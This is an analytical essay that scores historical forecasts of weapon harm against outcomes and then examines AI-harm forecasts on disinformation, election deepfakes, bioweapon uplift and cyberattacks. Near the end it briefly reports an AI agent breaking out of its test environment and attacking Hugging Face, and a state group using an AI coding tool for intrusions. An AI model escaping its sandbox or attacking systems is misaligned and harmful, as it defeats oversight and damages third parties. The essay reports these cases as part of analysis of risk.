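Non-state groups adopted small drones, as the security officials expected, though mostly in places that were already violent. Mexican cartels drop explosives from them, and in July 2024 a grenade dropped from a drone killed a ten-year-old boy in an attack that the Colombian army blamed on a rebel group. Wray's forecast was at best early, because no terrorist had killed anyone in the United States with a drone by the time Russia invaded Ukraine, more than four years after his testimony.

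### Price was right, jamming was missing

The forecasts of cost were good. The drones that Ukrainian and Russian pilots steer into targets using video goggles cost about $400 to $500 each, less than an M16 rifle. The ICRC had predicted a similar price for mass-produced blinding lasers, but no army mass-produced them, so that forecast remains untested. Drones got cheap because hobbyists and film-makers had already created a mass market for motors, batteries and cameras, mostly from China.

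The forecasters mostly overlooked the failure rate. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets. Russian jamming was a leading cause, along with bad weather, broken parts and pilot error. The average number of drones needed for one hit is

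1 ÷ (1 − failure rate)

which gives 2.5 drones at a failure rate of 60% and 5 at 80%. At $500 each, a hit costs between $1,250 and $2,500. The weapon is far from unstoppable, and still so cheap that armies can afford to lose most of what they launch. Watling and Reynolds credited drones with 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

Both armies kept adapting. They changed radio frequencies every few weeks, and from 2024 they flew drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which nobody can jam. Authorities in Kherson hung nets over roads, much as Scharre had suggested. The film does not allow for this kind of contest, and the open letter does not discuss it. A forecast that ignores it will soon be too high or too low, because harm per drone falls when a new jammer arrives and rises again when pilots get round it.

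Most of the warnings also focused on terrorists or massacres. The largest users by far have been the Russian and Ukrainian armies, which have fired most of their drones at each other's soldiers. Hammes came closest to predicting this. The open letter foresaw major armies producing drones, but ones that needed no pilots, whereas Russia and Ukraine trained thousands of pilots.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

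In the best-known case, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters a year earlier. They described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The experts did not establish that the drones were in that mode when they struck, or that the drones killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack.

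In October 2023 a Ukrainian company, Saker, told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks on Russian targets without a human operator. Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that finds and selects targets by itself. Both sources had reasons to exaggerate, Saker to attract customers and Ukrainian intelligence to make Russia look dangerous, and nobody has published independent evidence for either claim. McAvoy and colleagues' report mentions at least one case in which a drone with AI on board apparently selected a target without human oversight. Activists told the Associated Press that armies had deployed such drones in a few instances but not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

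Better evidence will be hard to get, because the same aircraft can attack under a pilot's control or by itself, depending on its software, and investigators can seldom tell which from the wreckage. Many drones in Ukraine are now partly autonomous. The pilot picks out a tank or a truck, and the software tracks it over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. A human still chooses the target, so these weapons fall outside the open letter's definition, but the software would need only a modest addition to search for targets itself.

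Some weapons already chose their own targets before 2015. Since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a flying munition that searches for enemy radars and dives onto any it detects, although a radar is much easier to identify than a combatant. For weapons that hunt people, the signatories of 2015 were right that the technology was years rather than decades away. Eleven years later, use of these weapons is still rare and poorly documented, so there is no field evidence to test what the signatories said about massacres.

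### The laser ban as a model

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons used the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as their example of states forbidding a weapon before its widespread use. The open letter cites the protocol, and Human Rights Watch told delegates that autonomous weapons and blinding lasers raised the same fears about civilians, about spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and about gaps in existing law. It also said the protocol had not held back useful lasers, such as those in eye surgery. In 2015 Human Rights Watch hoped that states would start formal negotiations at the end of 2016 and finish within two years.

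That same month the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that the ban on blinding lasers was a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. In her view, bans tend to succeed when the weapon has little military value and the prohibited category is narrow and clear. Unlike blinding lasers, autonomous weapons do not meet those conditions. Armies already used some and wanted more.

Human Rights Watch conceded that "blinding lasers" refers to one type of weapon and "fully autonomous weapons" to a broad class, and that lasers would not have transformed warfare. But it concluded that the greater importance of autonomous weapons makes a ban more urgent. Stop Killer Robots' *Lessons from CCW Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* similarly replies that the humanitarian harm is the same whatever military use the weapon may have. Both are reasons to want a ban, but Crootof's point was about whether states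 would agree to one, and states are least willing to give up weapons that could transform war.

### Geneva, November 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the CCW, the treaty to which the laser protocol belongs. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

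But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the review conference the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

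On 21 November, the delegates agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down.

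With lasers, the United States dropped its opposition within a year. Neither Washington nor Moscow has shown any sign of doing that here.

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the drones that did most of the harm to civilians near the front in Ukraine. The ban that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2015 exempted remote-controlled armed drones, and the laws of war already forbid drone pilots to deliberately attack civilians.

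## Which parts of harm forecasts fail, and why?

Twelve forecasts from the earlier sections are specific enough to compare with events. Seven were too high, four were too low, and one, about small drones, was too high for one place and too low for another.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome | Error | Part that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed and seriously injured in air raids on Britain, 1937–39 | Air Staff and other British planners | 46,102 in London, 1940–41 | About 47 times too high | Harm per use, then scale of use |
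| Psychiatric casualties of air raids, 1938 | Specialists advising the Ministry of Health | Clinics saw few | Far too high, no reliable ratio | Harm per use |
| Damage to British houses per ton of bombs, 1930s | British planners | More damage per ton than expected | Too low | Harm per use |
| Germans made homeless per ton of bombs, 1942 | Frederick Lindemann | 14 at most, against 100 to 200 | At least 7 to 14 times too high | Harm per use |
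| Twenty Japanese cities burned out with 1,700 tons, 1943 | American air intelligence | 1,665 tons burned a quarter of Tokyo's buildings | Too high | Harm per use |
| Casualties around French rail yards, 1944 | British government scientists | 46% of the estimate | 2.2 times too high | Response |
| Deaths in six Japanese cities, 1944 | American target planners | About 330,000 in all Japan, on the main count | At least 1.8 times too high | Response |
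| Burns from white phosphorus smoke shells, 1980 | Treaty negotiators | Burned civilians in Gaza and Lebanon, no full count | Too low | Manner of use |
| Soldiers blinded by lasers, 1989–95 | Red Cross experts and campaigners | Few documented cases | Far too high | Scale of use |
| Dud rate of the M85 bomblet | Manufacturer and owner governments | About 10% in Lebanon, against 1% or less | About 10 times too low | Failure rate |
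| Civilians hurt by American drone strikes | US officials | In Afghanistan, ten times the risk per attack of manned aircraft | Too low | Manner of use |
| Attacks with small drones, 2016–17 | Western security officials | Armies became the main users | Too high for Western cities, too low for Ukraine | Manner of use |

Two rows in the table are forecasts only in a loose sense. The negotiators of 1980 never estimated burns from smoke shells, but they exempted the shells because they assumed any burns would be incidental. The claims about drones mostly concerned past strikes. The table omits other forecasts because they can't be checked against outcomes. The 1972 napalm report gave no numbers, Germany never dropped gas on Britain, and weapons that choose human targets are still too rare to provide enough evidence.

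Five of the twelve errors were in estimates of harm per use, all in forecasts of bombing. They arose when forecasters took a rate from exceptional raids, or from bombs that hit a building, and multiplied it by the whole tonnage. Forecasters mostly understood what one weapon does to a house or a body. The fire trials at Dugway were a good guide to what a bomb does when it lands inside a house, and doctors were right about napalm burns and damaged retinas.

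Forecasts for the later weapons were wrong mostly about who would use them, how often and against whom. Bombing planners could usually name the target city and estimate the tonnage, so they mainly had to guess the harm per ton. Nobody had a comparable plan for how lasers or quadcopters would be used.

### Scoring the technology forecasters

People who forecast which weapons will exist seem to do much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory scored predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The predictions came from a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of an army study group, and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer.

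Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements from these, for instance that infantry would carry a small precision weapon able to destroy a tank. They left out statements too vague to check, anything on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and anything purely naval or aerial. Ten senior civilian scientists from the army then judged the statements in their own fields, and each statement received at least four verdicts. A statement counted as true if, anywhere in the world by 2020, the technology was for sale, was in use even experimentally, or had passed its tests as a complete system. The experts could give partial credit. When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to whoever knew the subject best.

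The 81 statements scored 0.76 on average. Of these, 66 (81%) scored at least 0.5, and 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, summarized this for the NATO Defense College as an accuracy of 76% or better.

| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
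| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

Forecasts for the three kinds of technology that handle information averaged 0.87, and those for the four that produce physical effects averaged 0.65. If both groups were equally predictable, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in 200 samples, or about once in 29 if half-right forecasts count as wrong. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct for computing and communications and less than half correct for everything else. The study's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could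 extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Part of the gap between that figure and Kott and Perconti's 76% comes from how each study scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within a margin of the predicted date equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast made in 1996 for 2020, the technology would have to arrive within about seven years of 2020. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail by that rule but succeed by Kott and Perconti's.

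### Why a weapon is easier to foresee than its victims

A forecast that a technology will exist comes true once one country has a working system. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because, they reasoned, nobody can observe a weapon's impact until a large war breaks out, and whether one does depends on politics. They also set aside what their sources had predicted about how armies would fight. These exclusions make sense in a study of technology, but they remove most of what determines harm. One of the 81 statements was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Whether or not it was true, nobody could have inferred from it that drone pilots would hunt cyclists in Kherson.

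A harm forecast also has more ways to go wrong. Suppose a forecaster has a 76% chance of being roughly right about each of its five parts, and that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely:

0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.25

The forecaster would get all five right only a quarter of the time.

Forecasts also fail because opponents and victims respond in ways that physics can't predict. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes how American officials in the early 1970s fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, assuming that the Soviet Union would not match this for a generation. The Soviet Union matched it quickly, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads each. Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology at Stanford University, calls this assumption the fallacy of the last move, a term from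 the weapons scientist Herbert York. The planners in the table who ignored evacuation made the same mistake about civilians.

### How scoring can flatter a forecaster

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for evidence that long-range forecasting works and concluded that little can be learned from old forecasts. It named Kott and Perconti's paper among the studies with the faults it described. Forecasters rarely recorded how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90%. Many predictions were also too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no mention of how accurate they had to be to count as reliable.

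Easy predictions also raise the score. One of the 81 statements was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, which most people could have predicted in 1999. A fair test would compare the experts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time or a straight-line projection of past data, but Kott and Perconti had no such baseline. Their list also contains statements that contradict each other. One writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020 and another expected none on any ground or air platform, so one of them was almost bound to be right.

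When a writer said that a technology might arrive if research went well, the study also scored this as a claim that it would arrive. This gave cautious writers too much credit for hits and too much blame for misses. Another weakness is that the 89% figure counts research that is still active. Armies fund research that their advisers recommend, so a forecast of this kind can help make itself true. The study's timing works against the forecasters, because it came out in 2018, when technologies still had two years left to arrive.

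The most serious gap, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them. Assessments of harm forecasts have the same problem. Nobody predicted the Hamburg firestorm, so it has no row in the table. The first row counts only the dead and the badly hurt, so the British planners' score does not reflect the two million people who became homeless. A forecaster can therefore score well by predicting a few obvious harms and leaving out the rest.

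### What tests leave out

Weapons tests don't always correct bad forecasts, because the testers choose the ground, the crew, the target and the age of the ammunition, and each choice can make a weapon perform better than it would in war. Testers also decide what counts as a failure, and the makers of the M85 counted only armed duds. And tests can't measure how soldiers will behave around civilians, because there are none on a test range.

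Tests also usually lack a clever enemy. Lin gives two American examples from image recognition. Developers trained one experimental system to spot missiles using images of a single missile seen at a slant. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, while reporting 90% confidence in its wrong answers. In the other case, a squad of Marines got past a system that recognised people by how they moved, by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree, and doing somersaults for more than 1,000 feet. Both tests exposed failures that the original conditions would have hidden, because the testers changed the conditions in the first and the Marines tried to beat the system in the second.

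In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Testing*, a review of Pentagon testing policy. It describes a different problem, which is that the Pentagon usually starts testing after engineers have settled a weapon's design. Programmes often begin with optimistic assumptions about how the tests will go, and when the tests expose faults, costs rise, schedules slip and the weapon ends up doing less than planned. By then the programme has spent so much that its managers have a strong incentive to play down faults.

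In nearly half of the programmes GAO examined, officials had not consulted testers when they planned how to buy the weapon. Air Force testers said they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiation to get data and computer models from the contractor. Navy testers said managers put off contacting them while dealing with technical problems. GAO also found that most test plans had no process for collecting soldiers' opinions throughout testing. That matters for harm as well as performance, because soldiers are most likely to know where and how they would fire the weapon.

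GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles, getting regular feedback from users, and using digital twins (computer models that mirror a particular weapon). Army testers told GAO that simulations let them run far more trials than a range allows, including in weather the range doesn't have that day. This would help with known causes of failure, but a simulation includes only the causes its builders know about, and nobody has established why so many armed M85s failed to explode in Lebanon. GAO aimed to get useful weapons to troops faster and did not study civilian harm, so its findings show weaknesses in the system that produces failure rates but not how far any particular rate is wrong.

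The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Two Democratic members of Congress wrote in an August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of them (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

### The Pentagon's test office

In 1983, Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee weapons tests in realistic conditions. M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed embarrassingly in trials. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, explains that realistic tests matter because a weapon can meet every technical specification and still be useless in combat.

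In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to cut staff and drop work the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and expected to save $300 million a year.

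In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), the office's staff said that after the changes they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes but found that the office could now oversee less. Staff saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings, though GAO did not report that this had already happened.

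The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to the Warren letter. POGO counted a fall from 251 to 152 by comparing public versions of the list. By either count the office dropped more than a third, though some of those programmes had ended or merged with others. The XM7, the army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family, lost its operational oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026.

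The office also took its annual reports off its public website, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The reports gave unclassified test results for major weapons. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to compare test results with what later happens in a war. King and colleagues exposed the error in the M85's dud rate by making that kind of comparison.

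### Who gains from a high or a low number

Lin explains why people inside the system tend to expect too much of new weapons. A programme manager competes for money with other managers and can't prove a weapon's worth if someone cancels it early, so frank reports of trouble are rare. Lin calls deliberate overstatement strategic misrepresentation. People can also overstate a weapon's prospects sincerely, through motivated reasoning, because they hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence. Outsiders can seldom tell which is happening, and the effect on decisions may be the same.

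Lin also blames rivalry between the armed services and a "can-do" culture in which doubts look like defeatism. The rail gun fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. Navy officials and contractors called it revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

Lin wrote about performance and did not discuss campaigners or civil defence, but his argument suggests that sellers and users understate harm while campaigners and civil defence planners overstate it. Six rows of the table fit this pattern. British planners, their psychiatric advisers and the opponents of laser weapons overstated the harm. The owners of the M85, the negotiators who exempted smoke shells and the defenders of drone strikes understated it. The forecast about small drones fits only in part.

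Five rows do not fit the rule. Lindemann and the American planners who wanted to burn Japanese cities were users, and all three of their forecasts were too high. The harm was the purpose of those raids, so enthusiasm for the weapon pushed the forecasts up. A better rule is that users overstate the harm they intend and understate the harm they don't. This version fits nine rows instead of six, but it came from the same table, so testing it would take new cases.

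The other two exceptions remain exceptions after the revision. Zuckerman's side wanted a low estimate of French casualties at the rail yards, yet its own estimate was too high. British civil defence planners understated damage to houses. Bernal and Garwood's forecast for Coventry, which is not in the table, probably erred in the same direction.

Self-interest may also explain less than it seems to. Many of the officials who relied on the British casualty rate had inherited it and had nothing to gain from its being too high. Civil defence planners also have a good reason to prepare for more casualties than they think most likely, since having too few hospital beds may lead to deaths, while having too many mostly wastes money. The mistake is to pass the higher number on as if it were the best estimate, because the next department may add its own safety margin to it.

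Lin recommends countering optimism with independent technical reviews and teams whose job is to find faults in a plan. The cases give this some support. Tizard and Blackett were right to doubt Lindemann's figures, and the Air Staff's operations branch was right about the Japanese tonnage. But people remember dissenters who were right, and nobody has counted those who objected to good forecasts.

### Too few cases, and famous ones

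Seven of the eleven forecasts with a clear direction were too high. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least seven of eleven would be too high about 27% of the time, so the table is weak evidence that harm forecasts are generally too high.

The rows are not independent either. The first seven all concern bombing in one war. The psychiatric forecast carried over the error in the casualty estimate, and the two Japanese forecasts came from the same planning effort.

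Historians and campaigners also write about forecasts that failed in interesting ways, and would have little to say about a ministry that expected 300 casualties when there were 280. Most weapon reviews stay in government files, so both their successes and their failures are missing from the record. Lin's examples are selective too, because he chose technologies that people had called revolutionary. Open Philanthropy complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of a few hits or a few misses that the writer picked.

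Some forecasts also changed the outcomes, as with the evacuation of London and the cancelled laser rifle. A few forecasts can be compared with what happened to people who had not yet responded. Barcelona's figures show that the casualty rate in the British forecast was too high whatever Londoners did, while the first great raid on Tokyo roughly supports the American forecast's ratio of deaths to lost homes. Most of the other rows have no such comparison, and part of their error may have arisen because people believed the forecast.

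## Which forecasts of AI harm have events put to the test?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage a user typed, and held back the full version because people might misuse it. That warning can now be checked against nearly eight years of events. It is harder to score later warnings that faked recordings would sway elections and that AI would help people make biological weapons or break into computers. The calculation used for weapons still applies, with one output or one finished task replacing one bomb.

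### GPT-2 and its successors

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. When OpenAI announced the model, it imagined people using such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that his team had quickly found it easy to produce malicious-looking text. Unlike most people who warn about AI, he also gave a rough date. According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*, he was "not sounding the alarm" yet, but that might change after two or three more years of progress.

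OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, from a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) in February to the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study risks and benefits.

In November OpenAI published its findings. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI felt more comfortable releasing the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774 million version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was technically possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists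 and anarchists. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

GPT-2's tendency to wander off topic probably explains the lack of misuse better than OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. After November anyone could download the full model, yet no large campaign that used it came to light. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once outputs were "more reliable and coherent", meaning once the model failed less often.

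OpenAI (2019) predicted in August that the problems of large models would grow, and warned that an easy-to-use public interface would bring in unskilled users. ChatGPT provided such an interface in November 2022, three years and nine months after Clark spoke, so his forecast of two or three years was slightly too short.

OpenAI found that its early forecasts of misuse had been too narrow. In a 2022 review of how people had misused GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, it reported stopping hundreds of actors, many of them for uses its first assessments had not emphasized, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

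The original fears later came true. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write Spanish articles attacking the United States, which mainstream Latin American outlets then published. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under the names of seven invented reporters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes a network that began a romance and investment scam by using ChatGPT to write replies to golf posts by American men in their forties who worked in medicine.

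The 2019 forecast therefore overestimated the harm from GPT-2 but correctly predicted the kinds of harm that later models caused. Whether it was right about the amount of harm remains untested. OpenAI publishes cases of misuse it has caught on its own service, but these give little indication of how many it missed, or of misuse by people who run other companies' models on their own computers.

### The elections of 2024

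In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years. It added that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". About half the world's people lived in countries due to hold national elections that year.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, checked the warning after the elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. For every case in *WIRED*'s database of AI-made political content from around the world, they asked whether its makers had meant to deceive and what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the 78 cases involved no deception. According to a passage quoted in *Reason*, each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring a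 voice actor, a video editor or somebody good with Photoshop. One video in the database showed a hired actor and contained no AI.

The two had predicted before the elections that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse, so they were judging their own forecast. A database of known cases also misses fakes that nobody recognised and those that people shared in private messages. The cost comparison covers one fake at a time, but AI saves much more for someone who wants a thousand different recordings, each aimed at a different town. Still, 78 cases worldwide, half of them harmless, fall far short of what the Forum's warning implied.

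The best-known American case came in January, when New Hampshire voters received a phone call in a copy of President Biden's voice telling them to stay away from the primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, but a jury acquitted him of the charges in 2025. Nobody repeated the tactic that year. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and hurricane relief. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, thought the deepfakes had done some damage by stirring up partisan hostility.

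Researchers disagree about why so little happened. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that observers overestimated AI's influence on results. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, writes that people share political falsehoods to show which side they are on, so making a fake more polished has little extra effect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews in Taiwan and India, reports that influencers and political consultants kept their use of AI obvious or flattering because a hidden, hostile fake could bring legal trouble and ruin their reputation.

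The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If voters' demand for falsehoods limits the number of fakes, better and cheaper AI should change little. If fear of the consequences limits it, fakes should multiply as soon as campaigns decide they can get away with using them.

### The midterms of 2026

By the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns seemed much less worried about the consequences. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material, most of which did not tell viewers. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes attack ads featuring defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The count of 220 is not directly comparable with the 78 from 2024, which covered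 political content worldwide rather than only American ads, but it does favour the explanation that campaigns held back in 2024 partly out of fear.

The makers also differed from those in most warnings. They were mainly domestic campaigns and their allies, who aired the fakes on television under their own names. Raw Story, a left-leaning site, reported that Republicans were the heavy users. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so the ads cannot have decided the national result in Republicans' favour. Their effect on individual races is unknown.

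Experts also fear that deepfakes could do harm without fooling anyone, because voters might start to doubt genuine footage. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that they raised this concern after a deepfake ad in the Texas race between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. Chatbots are unlikely to help voters tell real footage from fake. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. They found that the chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

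The warnings were mostly about deliberate deception, and much less about chatbots giving wrong answers to voters' practical questions. NPR reported in November 2026 that in a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says the ordinary website gave comparable results.

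At an error rate of 14%, and if errors are independent, a voter who asks five questions has a better than even chance of at least one bad answer:

1 − 0.86⁵ = 0.53

The test did not measure how many voters asked, or how many missed a deadline or went to the wrong place as a result, so nobody can say whether the wrong answers did more harm than the deepfakes. But a failure rate this high, across many users, could do more harm than a few dozen fakes that most people never saw.

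### Biology

Warnings about biological weapons concern an event so rare that its absence proves little. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how much recent AI abilities might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and their answers implied a two- to fivefold increase. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a strong team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

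No epidemic of the kind forecast has happened. But two years without one would be 97% likely if the risk were 1.5% a year and 99.4% likely if it were 0.3%, so this is little evidence for either figure over the other. The forecast can be checked sooner by measuring one of its parts, how much a model helps someone without training.

Experiments on whether AI models help people plan biological attacks usually compare people who have the internet with people who have the internet and a model. In January 2024 OpenAI reported such a trial with 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students. Access to the model raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but these gains could have been due to chance. A RAND study published the same month found no significant difference between the plans that teams wrote with and without a model.

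Later models did better on written tasks. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on a written plan, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections partly because of this roughly 2.5-fold difference.

Laboratory work is a harder test than a written plan. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted standard biology procedures over eight weeks. Only 5.2% of those with AI finished the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold gain, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the trial cannot rule out a large benefit or none at all.

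The gap between Anthropic's result and Active Site's resembles the gap between the M85 bomblet's performance on the test range and on the battlefield, except that here the easier test made the danger look greater. A plan can earn good marks and still fail when someone who has never worked in a laboratory tries to carry it out. But Active Site's trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about how much later models would help a trained biologist.

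### Break-ins

Evidence on computer security is stronger and comes mostly from real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included passwords that did not work.

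In February 2026 Amazon's security team described a case closer to the original fear about novices. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when they met good defences. AI increased the number of attacks that unskilled people could carry out, but did not make each attack more dangerous.

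These disclosures come from companies that sell AI or protection against it. Anthropic could present its case as proof that it is vigilant, and Amazon sells security services. Neither company published a total, and victims have reasons to stay quiet.

Two other harms came about in ways that warnings about attackers mostly left out. Fortune (2026) reported that in July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, with no human attacker involved. Linford (2026) reported in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency had privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. In that case the response to the threat did the damage, as when British hospitals sent patients home in 1939 to make room for casualties who did not come.

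### How errors about the pace of AI spread

Every forecast of AI harm contains an assumption about how good the models will be, and those assumptions have mostly been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

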